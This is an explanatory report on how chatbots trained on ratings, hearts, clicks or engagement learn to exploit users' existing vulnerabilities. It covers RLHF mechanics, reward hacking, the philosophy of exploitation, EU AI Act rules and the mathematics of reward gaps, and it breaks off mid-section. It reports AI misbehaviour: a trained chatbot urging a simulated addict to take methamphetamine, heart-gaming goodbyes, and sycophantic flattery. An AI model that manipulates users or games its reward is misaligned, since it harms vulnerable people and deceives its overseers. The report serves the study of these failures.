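# How trained AI systems come to exploit existing human vulnerabilities for reward

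## The claim and the training methods behind it

An AI system trained on people's reactions, such as their ratings or how long they stay, can score highly by serving them well or by exploiting a weakness they already have. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give an example of such exploitation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, for which they trained a chatbot to get thumbs-ups from simulated users. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll describes one of these users, Pedro, who has a methamphetamine addiction. Pedro asks whether a small dose would help him through the working week, and the chatbot tells him to take it. The trained chatbot still gave good advice when a user's profile described someone independent rather than someone who relied on its advice.

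The chatbot's behaviour came from an ordinary training method and an ordinary measure of success, and nobody told it to look for people like Pedro.

### How training raises the probability of rewarded outputs

An optimizer is a procedure that repeatedly adjusts something to increase a chosen number. When engineers train a language model, a program that writes text by predicting which words come next, the optimizer adjusts the billions of internal numbers that determine how the program responds. Researchers call the trained system's rule for choosing a response a policy, and they express it as probabilities. Asked "Should I quit my job?", a chatbot might reply with questions 60% of the time and cheer the user on 5% of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the policy as π(y | x),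 the probability of response y given prompt x. The number that training pushes the policy to increase is the reward, a score given to each pair of prompt and response.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning works. Engineers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, and rate them according to the reward. They then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. They repeat this over a great many prompts.

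How far the probabilities move depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy toward high reward and away from its starting behaviour. Engineers usually limit this movement with a penalty for drifting too far. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot responds to a user's bad plan with a flattering answer 10% of the time and a candid one 90% of the time, and the flattering answer scores one point more. The flattering answer's probability rises to about 45% at a pressure of 2 and about 86% at a pressure of 4.

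The calculation does not account for why a response scored well, so a point of reward earned by exploiting someone's loneliness raises a response's probability by the same factor as a point earned by giving good advice.

A reward can also shape what people see without any change to the model. In best-of-N selection, the system drafts several responses, scores each, and sends only the top one. Shapira and colleagues show that this has much the same effect as training, with more drafts meaning stronger optimization for the reward.

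### Where the reward comes from

Designers want to benefit the user, but no one can measure that benefit directly. True human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Developers therefore train on a proxy reward, which is a measurable stand-in for that benefit, such as a thumbs-up.

For chatbots, the usual stand-in has been the judgement of paid raters, who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Raters are far too slow to score every response generated in training, so developers use their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer and supplies the reward from then on. The reward model gives each response a score, and it is trained so that the further one response's score is above another's, the higher the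 predicted chance that raters will choose it.

A company that uses paid raters can still train its models for engagement, depending on what it asks the raters to judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the character chatbots that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, and one of their tasks was to rank responses by how engaging they were. The stated goal was engagement, which the team measured as how regularly people used the chatbots and how much the active users did with them. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after launch improved on the baseline, the best by 8.8% in regularity of use and 19.4% in amount of use.

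Users' reactions are cheaper, since companies already have them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user of Meta's assistant would put a heart on a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to a tenth. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with user retention, which the company cares about. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of messages that a new user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a heart is only a practical proxy for satisfaction.

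Developers can also replace human users with a language model that writes the user's replies and gives the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Williams and colleagues did this because repeatedly exposing real people to a chatbot that might encourage drug use would have been costly and ethically fraught. The feedback from this method is only as realistic as the simulation.

Users' behaviour can also supply the reward signal. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai Research's app, where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In one of their schemes, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back. They used the resulting reward model for best-of-N selection. In live tests, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more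 than 30%.

Advertising offers a still more direct signal. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took pairs of past Facebook ads that differed only in their wording and used the click rates to train a language model to write text that gets more clicks per view. In a ten-week trial in 2024 with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those with this model got a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those with a model trained to imitate well-written ads. The team note that advertisers really want purchases. Purchases are so rare per view that the data are too noisy to train on, so the team used clicks instead. Even a purchase is only weak evidence that the buyer is better off.

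Most large systems mix several of these. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it tries to reward, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy does well on the proxy reward but badly on what the proxy stands for. Skalse and colleagues (2022) formally defined a proxy as hackable if, for some pair of policies, it gives the truly worse one the higher score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates this definition.

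The heart experiment includes a harmless example of a model exploiting a user habit. Users tend to leave a heart when they sign off, and messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. When Han and colleagues weighted hearts heavily, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Hearts still rose by 28%, while the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

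Most proxy rewards can be hacked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) recounts a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, setting aside proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The theorem shows only that some bad policy with a good score exists among all possible policies. It doesn't establish whether training will produce such a policy or how bad it would be.

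Companies do catch some of this. The reward model scored the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high rate, but the amount of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the reward model beyond the range where its scores were meaningful, and they now aim to keep that win rate below 65%. But they caught the problem because engagement fell, and a chatbot that raised engagement by feeding a user's dependence on it would do very well on the same check.

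### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting exploitation from systems of this kind rests on four claims.

1. For some people in some situations, the proxy reward is higher for an output that harms them than for one that helps them.
2. Training finds such outputs and makes them more probable.
3. The resulting behaviour reaches susceptible users, meaning users whose reactions reward an output that is bad for them. This can happen by targeting, where the policy behaves exploitatively toward susceptible users and normally toward others. It can also happen by a threshold shift, where the policy cannot tell users apart and becomes readier to give the exploitative output to everyone.
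4. Companies deploy systems trained on rewards of this kind.

If all four hold, some systems now in use exploit weaknesses that their users already had, because training rewarded them for it. The argument requires only that the wrong output sometimes scores higher and that training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to intend the exploitation. The engineers may want a chatbot that people like, and users may be sincere when they press the heart button. The model doesn't have to want anything or have any concept of a victim.

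Each of the premises is disputed, and they are open to quite different kinds of doubt.

Reward and benefit often go together, which is why people train models on user reactions. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose and fell together across responses, although hearts and safety diverged. Williams and colleagues expect that many real people, in a conversation resembling therapy, would rate a hard truth above validation of a habit they know is bad for them, but argue that a small minority who rate the other way may be enough to cause the problem. That is a fair reply to the objection that most users are sensible, but it does not show that this minority exists outside the simulation or how much extra reward its members give.

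Shapira and colleagues show that training barely changes how often a model produces a harmful output if the starting policy almost never produces it. In the invented example above, a flattering answer that starts at one in a thousand, instead of one in ten, reaches only about 5% at a pressure of 4. A developer who makes harmful responses very rare before this stage therefore has some protection, at least against moderate pressure. How much protection has to be determined by experiment, and the chatbot that advised Pedro had already been through safety training when Williams and colleagues began.

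Targeting a person's weaknesses requires information about that person. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model trained on paid raters generally has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. A chatbot with a memory of past conversations does have information about the person who will react. Meta's ad-writing model has none. It takes the advertiser's draft as input and produces wording for whoever sees the ad, so if that wording exploits a weakness, it does so without singling anyone out. A threshold shift should be easier to notice than targeting, because everybody gets the changed behaviour, including people who have no weakness to exploit and are inclined to complain.

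The sharpest disagreement is about what companies train on. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, though the company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. By contrast, Meta's and Chai's own papers openly describe optimizing for hearts, clicks and continued conversation. OpenAI, by its own account, also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

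The denial also leaves out model selection. A company can keep time spent and return visits out of the reward and still use them to choose which model to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that OpenAI tested several candidates for the April update on some of its users. One version stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released it over the objections of the team that checks the chatbot's tone. Choosing among a few finished models by their return rate is best-of-N selection on a larger scale. It applies far less pressure than reinforcement learning because there are so few candidates, but it pushes in the same direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that by October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had sent staff a memo whose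 goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

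## What counts as a vulnerability, and what counts as exploiting it

Few people would defend a chatbot that tells a man with an addiction to take methamphetamine, but most cases are harder to judge. If a widow talks to a companion app every night, the app may be relieving her loneliness or prolonging it, and her return visits count as the same reward either way. Telling the two apart requires definitions of vulnerability and exploitation, and philosophers disagree about both.

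### Lasting traits and passing situations

In this report, a vulnerability is a trait or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence against their own interest. A child who picks up languages quickly is easy to influence, but that isn't a vulnerability because learning a language doesn't go against the child's interest.

Some vulnerabilities are long-lasting. A person who reads poorly may struggle with small print for decades, and cognitive decline usually gets worse. Other vulnerabilities begin with an event, such as a bereavement or a debt, and may pass. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds classify vulnerabilities by source. Inherent vulnerability is part of being human and includes illness and dependence on care. Situational vulnerability comes from context, such as poverty or isolation.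 Pathogenic vulnerability comes from responses meant to help, as when a system designed to comfort someone deepens their dependence on it.

How long a weakness lasts affects what a trained system can learn about it. A company can store a lasting trait in a profile or infer it from a customer's age, while a temporary situation may show only in what the person types that week. Xu and colleagues observe that someone can become vulnerable within months, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. The same person may also be hard to mislead about facts but quick to grow attached to a friendly voice. The bioethicist Florencia Luna therefore recommends thinking of vulnerability in layers instead of labels, with a person being vulnerable with respect to something, in relation to someone, under certain conditions.

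Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people are vulnerable to particular others, who acquire a duty to protect the interests they have power over. Natali Helberger and colleagues applied this idea to online commerce and called it "digital vulnerability". On their account, the vulnerability lies partly in the design of the shop, because a seller that observes its customers, experiments on them and tailors the shop to each one can find a weak moment in almost anyone.

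If everyone is vulnerable, however, the word no longer distinguishes anyone. The ethicists Schroeder and Gefenas, whom Xu and colleagues cite, complain that research ethics uses the concept too vaguely to guide judgement and too broadly to separate one risk from another. That is a good objection to rules that protect "the vulnerable" as a class, but it matters less here because training does not need classes. A policy responds to whatever in its input predicts reward, and "I haven't slept since the funeral" can predict reward without anyone having labelled the user as bereaved. Children are a partial exception. Xu and colleagues want age to count from the start, because the main risk to a child is that thousands of ordinary chats teach a false picture of human relationships, which no single conversation would reveal.

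### Taking unfair advantage

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. The definition requires both unfairness and a benefit. A chess player who attacks a weak defence benefits from an opponent's weakness but doesn't exploit them, because the attack is fair. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them but don't exploit them, because nobody gains from the insults. A hospital does gain from interns who work long hours for low pay, so it may be exploiting them.

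The victim may also gain from exploitation. In an example associated with the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's work, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price. For Wertheimer, the fair price is what the water would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side lacks information or faces undue pressure. On this view, exploitation leaves people worse off than they should be, even when they gain from the exchange.

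Philosophers have not agreed on a formula for fairness. Pressure alone does not make a deal unfair, since someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich and has no complaint. An unequal split of the gains does not make a deal unfair either. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gain from the trade, but it would be odd to say she is exploiting the seller.

Chatbots rarely charge by the answer, so Wertheimer's price test does not apply directly, but the point about baselines does. A company may be able to show that lonely users feel better with its companion app than with nothing, but the hiker is also glad to have met the seller. It is more useful to compare the reply with another that the same system could have given at the same cost, perhaps one that comforted the widow and also encouraged her to ring her sister. Falling short of that alternative is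 not enough to make a reply exploitative, since every product falls short of the best version of itself. The shortfall must also be rewarded because of the person's weakness.

### Persuasion, error, service and manipulation

Plenty of influence on vulnerable people is harmless or good. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, treat influence as persuasion when it is open about what it is doing, gives accurate information and lets people weigh it for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine because its training data were wrong may do serious harm, but this is an honest error rather than exploitation, because the chatbot gets no extra reward from the patient's weakness. A chatbot that gives a worried parent a correct answer at three in the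 morning is serving a need, even though it receives gratitude because the parent is worried.

Manipulation is harder to separate from exploitation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. Researchers represent this with a diagram of the system's actions, the person's state of mind and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the actions to the reward through the person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. It may never act on the incentive, for instance because training stopped too early. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour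 serves an objective. They use the term to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, and say they take no view on whether the system has a mind.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that when someone knows about the influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Harm is the most contested element. Under one definition they discuss, an action harms a person who would have been better off, on balance, without it. This is hard to apply to a recommender system because people's beliefs and tastes change all the time anyway, so someone has to decide how they would have changed without the system.

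Manipulation and exploitation overlap, but each can occur without the other. A government that makes organ donation the default takes advantage of people's inertia, which some would call manipulation, but it hardly exploits them. A man who openly charges a thirsty person an exorbitant price for water in the desert exploits them without manipulating them. Manipulation also doesn't require lies, since someone can keep a nervous traveller off a plane by describing real crashes.

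### Whether something without intentions can exploit

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition tends to lead firms to exploit human weaknesses even when nobody sets out to do harm. They compare a competitive market to supermarket checkout lines, where no line stays short for long because shoppers look for the shortest one. Sellers look for unusual profits in the same way, and some of those profits come from weaknesses such as a craving for sugar or a habit of misjudging what a loan will cost. If one firm doesn't exploit such a weakness, another will. The argument is weaker where customers learn from experience or regulators step in, and Akerlof and Shiller credit regulators and campaigners with much of the restraint that exists.

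Training on a reward resembles this market, with responses in the place of firms. But many entrepreneurs in a market actively look for openings, while training can reward only responses that the policy already sometimes produces.

Unlike a seller, a policy is not a person with motives, so one can object that it cannot exploit anyone, because exploitation requires an agent who takes the advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this objection some support. It distinguishes the source of a vulnerability from whoever gains by it, and finds it implausible that a social system that makes people vulnerable itself gains anything. A policy doesn't gain anything either, since its reward is only a score.

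The company that deploys the policy does gain, though, from subscriptions, advertising or purchases, and it chose the reward. Whether it can exploit its users unintentionally depends on whether exploitation requires intent. The encyclopedia leaves that question open, but it suggests that American society may have exploited women unintentionally by excluding them from law and medicine, which gave it highly qualified schoolteachers. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to reach it. A company that trains for engagement and never checks where the engagement comes from fits that description fairly well.

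Effect and selection are enough to hold the deployer responsible. The output must act on the weakness, and training must have kept the output because it worked. The second condition excludes accidents, and engineers could test it. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal to call a system an agent when it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Similarly, engineers could retrain a chatbot on users who do not reward the suspect output. If the output then disappears, the original users' reactions were sustaining it.

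How much blame the deployer deserves is a separate question. A firm that ignored a warning is more culpable than one that could not have foreseen the problem. But a system's unpredictability alone does not excuse the firm, and Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

### Finding a weakness and creating one

Pedro was addicted before he opened the chat, but training can also produce systems that create weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender system cannot get someone addicted in a single step, but that a capable one optimizing over many steps could gradually shift a user. A reward that counts only the next reaction creates an incentive to find weaknesses people already have, while a reward summed over months also creates one to produce new weaknesses.

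A system can still deepen a weakness without such an incentive. Xu and colleagues describe how unlimited reassurance calms an anxious person for a while but, over many repetitions, strengthens the demand for reassurance. The system is rewarded each time for responding to an anxiety that was already there, and its repeated replies make that anxiety worse. The distinction is therefore clearer for incentives than for effects. The main concern here is existing weaknesses, but the discussion of feeds ranked for engagement returns to systems that change what people want.

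Asking a user whether a system exploited her is especially problematic when the system created the weakness. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) argues that long interaction with a system can reshape a person's feelings while she still experiences them as authentically hers. She cannot easily notice what she has stopped caring about, because those same feelings used to tell her what mattered. If that is right, her approval is weak evidence that the system treated her well. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how often this happens.

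### The prohibition in EU law

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act forbids companies to sell, supply or use an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the exploitation has the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

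The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds bans on sexual images of people who did not consent and on child sexual abuse material, but leaves point (b) unchanged.

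Authorities have hardly used the provision. Most of the member states that the European Commission consulted for its first annual review saw no need to amend Article 5, largely because nobody yet had experience applying it. A Portuguese government summary of the review, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, notes that no breaches had been reported and that the Commission will monitor self-help and emotional-support chatbots.

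In its official guidelines, the European Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. An effect on behaviour is enough, even without intent. When discussing the neighbouring ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), the Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. On this reading, a company whose chatbot learned from users' ratings to exploit people in debt could be breaking the law, even if no engineer wanted that.

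The Commission is much stricter about who counts as vulnerable. It accepts that over-indebtedness, temporary unemployment and migration status may qualify as a specific social or economic situation, but it excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it. Unless the widow's age or a disability brings her under Article 5(1)(b), she would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a). That provision protects everybody, but only against subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision.

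It also matters whether a system singles people out. If it exploits people regardless of their particular vulnerabilities, as after a threshold shift, the Commission gives Article 5(1)(a) precedence. In the Commission's view, a system that unintentionally harms poor people more because of biased data does not automatically exploit them. It can count as exploiting them if the provider knows that it discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it.

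The legal concept protects fewer people than the philosophical one and has a stricter harm requirement. A chatbot whose flattery leads someone to waste an afternoon falls well outside it. The legal concept is broader in one respect, because the article does not require the exploiter to benefit.

### Four cases

The widow's loneliness surely raises the reward, because she would visit less if she had company. But it would also raise the reward of a service that was good for her, so it doesn't show that the app exploits her. Better evidence is her considered judgement, meaning what she would say about the conversations later if she knew their consequences. She may well be grateful. Xu and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. She may feel differently about a reply that pleaded with her to stay when she said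 goodnight, or about a year in which talking to the app became easier than talking to people and her friendships lapsed. Xu and colleagues think the harm usually lies in that kind of gradual change and not in any one sentence, so a definition of exploitation has to cover patterns of replies as well as single replies.

A man who has lost his rent money gambling sees an advertisement offering him free casino bets. The offer is open, and every word may be true. Another man, who spends £20 a month on gambling and enjoys it, sees the same advertisement and has no complaint. If an advertising system has learned to show the offer because people chasing their losses click on it most, it profits from the first man's compulsion, and he may say a month later that he wishes he had never seen it. An output's wording and honesty are therefore not enough to determine whether it is exploitative. The first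 man's debts might bring him under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, but whether his gambling disorder, if he has one, would also count as a disability is open to argument.

The third case is a frightened patient who describes a lump and asks whether it is cancer. The chatbot tells her it is almost certainly nothing, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. If the chatbot only misjudged the symptoms, this is honest error. One check is to remove the fear from her message, keep the symptoms, and see whether the answer changes. A change would suggest targeting. But an unchanged answer would not rule out exploitation, because training on frightened patients' ratings may have raised the chatbot's threshold for warning any patient. Judging the case therefore requires knowing where the reward came from as well as how the system behaves now.

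Her considered judgement can also mislead. If the lump turns out to be harmless, she may be thankful for the answer, though it was just as reckless. She should therefore judge it knowing the risk she was running at the time, as well as the outcome. Xu and colleagues point out that soothing someone can delay them from seeking help, so false comfort can do harm by successfully reassuring her.

In a final case, a user who has had a bad day asks a chatbot to tell him his poem is wonderful. He may reward the flattery more because he is insecure. But he asked for it and knows that it is flattery, and Carroll and colleagues accept that people can meaningfully consent to influence. If he would still endorse the exchange next week, it is hard to see how he has been wronged, and a designer who penalized it anyway would face a charge of paternalism. The judgment changes if he forgets that he asked for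 the praise and quits his job to publish his poems.

### A working test

In what follows, an output exploits a vulnerability if it meets two conditions:

1. The output earns more reward because of the weakness than it would earn from the same person without it.
2. The person's considered judgement would reject the output.

The reward in the first condition stands in for the exploiter's benefit, since a company generally picks a reward that serves its business. The second condition uses the affected person's own judgement in place of a theory of fairness, which philosophers have not agreed on. The test can be met even if nobody intended or concealed the result. It applies to loneliness as much as to old age, and to people who are better off with the system than with nothing.

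Nobody can observe either condition directly. Researchers cannot see how the same patient would act without her fear, so they have to compare her with similar patients who are calmer, or with herself on a calmer day. To learn people's considered judgement, researchers can ask them afterwards whether they approve of a change, or ask in advance, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month. Asking in advance is safer when the system may change the people being asked. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to answer at either time. The best evidence is then what she said while she still could, or what the people who know her well believe she would say.

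## Why a weakness is easy reward: the mathematics of the reward gap

Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's bad plan one time in five before training. How often it does so afterwards depends on how much more reward an endorsement earns than a candid answer, and on how strongly training optimizes for reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact relationship for an idealized form of training. Their analysis supports the claim that training finds exploitative outputs and makes them more common, but also identifies conditions under which training makes them rarer.

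### The covariance theorem

In symbols, this idealized training turns the base policy, meaning the model's behaviour before training, into

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward, β is the optimization pressure, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Mathematicians call this a tilted version of the base policy. If one response earns a point more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(β).

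A behaviour such as endorsing bad plans covers many different responses. Let g(x, y) equal 1 for every response that endorses the plan and 0 for every response that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

frequency after training − frequency before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(x)

where Cov is the covariance across the base policy's responses, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Endorsement therefore spreads exactly when, among the responses the model already gives, the endorsing ones tend to have larger values of exp(βr). Harm to the user changes the result only if it changes the reward.

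When the pressure is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in frequency ≈ β · p(1 − p) · reward gap

Here p is how often the base policy endorses the plan, and the reward gap is the average reward for endorsing it minus the average reward for candour. So under weak pressure, a behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the alternative's and less common if it is lower.

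Average rewards can mislead under strong pressure, because exp(βr) gives enormous weight to the few highest-scoring responses. In an invented example, candid answers always earn 1 point. Endorsements earn nothing, except for one in a hundred that happens to touch on a user's vulnerability and earns 5. The average gap is strongly negative, and at a pressure of 0.5 endorsement falls from 20% to 14% of responses. At a pressure of 2 it rises to 88%, and nearly all of those endorsements are the rare kind. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example in which strong pressure reverses the direction of change. A company that checks only average rewards could miss such a reversal.

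Real training proceeds in many small, noisy steps, so it may not match the ideal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a step-by-step version of the covariance formula, which turns out to be the Price equation that biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The paper tests the formula on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint on the test questions. Following a hint that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing among four options, so deference was correlated with reward and increased during training, and the formula closely tracked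 that increase.

The experiment used a narrow task and a model with only half a billion parameters, but it shows that a behaviour can spread even when the reward does not directly score it. A chatbot could become more flattering in the same way if its most useful answers also tended to be its warmest. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines.

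### Why rare behaviour is hard to amplify

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the base policy shows a behaviour half the time. It is 0.16 for a behaviour that appears one time in five and about 0.001 for one that appears one time in a thousand. With the same reward gap and the same weak pressure, training therefore changes the one-in-five behaviour about 160 times as much as the one-in-a-thousand behaviour.

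A behaviour's rarity holds it back less as the pressure grows. If every endorsement earns 0.4 more than every candid answer, a pressure of about 17 raises endorsement from one in a thousand answers to one in two. The factor also changes during training, because p in the step-by-step version is the behaviour's current frequency. Each small rise therefore makes the next one easier until the behaviour is common.

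A behaviour with a frequency of exactly zero would never grow, as Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a simulation with a short, fixed list of possible actions. A language model has no such list and gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the behaviours that don't grow are those too rare to appear during training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, studied training on tasks with checkable answers and concluded that the base model may limit how far such training can go in finding entirely original solutions. That limit offers little reassurance about exploitation, because flattery, false comfort and pleas to stay are all common in human writing, and a model trained on that writing doesn't need to invent them.

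### A worked example

The chatbot from the earlier example endorses a bad plan 20% of the time, and here the pressure is 5. Susceptible users give endorsement 0.4 more reward than candour, while other users give it 0.3 less. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each user gives all endorsements one reward and all candid answers another.

A frequency of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. For susceptible users, training multiplies those odds by exp(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, which gives 7.4 to 4, or 65%. For other users, it multiplies the odds by exp(5 × −0.3), or about 0.22, and endorsement falls to 5%. Both results assume that the policy can distinguish the two kinds of user from its input.

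If the system cannot tell users apart, it has to treat them all alike, and its reward is an average over all of them. If a quarter of users are susceptible, that average depends on how the other three quarters react.

| Users whose reactions determine the reward | Average reward gap | Endorsement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users only | +0.4 | 65% |
| Other users only, who prefer candour | −0.3 | 5% |
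| Everyone, if the other users are indifferent | +0.1 | 29% |
| Everyone, if the other users prefer candour | −0.125 | 12% |

The gap in this example is small. In the usual kind of reward model, a gap of 0.4 means people choose the endorsement over the candid answer about 60% of the time. That mild preference is enough to triple how often the chatbot gives the endorsement.

In the last two rows, the outcome depends on the users who have no weakness to exploit. If they are indifferent to flattery, a susceptible quarter of the users is enough to make the chatbot more flattering to everyone. If they mark flattery down by more than about 0.13 on average, they outweigh the susceptible quarter, and the chatbot becomes more candid with everyone, including the people who would have rewarded flattery. But their ratings stop protecting susceptible users once the policy can tell users apart. Experiments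 on mixed populations test how readily it learns to do this.

### What the reward model cannot see

The example pools users by averaging their rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that developers pool users differently when they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The paper studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's income is hidden context if the input contains only the question and the answer. So is a user's loneliness, unless it shows in what the user writes.

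Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. A model trained to predict numerical ratings learns the average rating instead. The difference matters when a few people care a great deal. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students' choices whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most students are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else. The poorer students need the information badly, but their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

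The same insensitivity can protect people from exploitation. Suppose a susceptible quarter of users rate endorsement 4 points higher than candour, while everyone else rates it 1 point lower. The average gap is +0.25, and at a pressure of 5 endorsement rises from 20% to 47%. If developers instead ask users to choose between the two answers, the susceptible users pick endorsement 98% of the time and the others 27% of the time. Endorsement then wins only 45% of comparisons, so the gap turns negative and endorsement falls from 20% to 8%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn more generally that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

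So the form of the reward matters as well as who gives it. Unlike votes, minutes and money give more weight to users who spend more of them. One user who can't stop talking to a companion app may contribute as many minutes as dozens of casual users, and a system trained on total minutes would then give that user dozens of times the weight of a casual user. For mild preferences, the form of the reward hardly matters, since repeating the calculation with choices between pairs gives almost the same figures as in the table.

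Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many it has. As a partial remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that a hidden factor divides people. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% when it was trained on both. A response that delights a lonely minority and annoys everybody else should also get a wide range, although one cannot tell from the range which group has the better judgement.

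### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap for one weakness, a mistaken belief. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, the team had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

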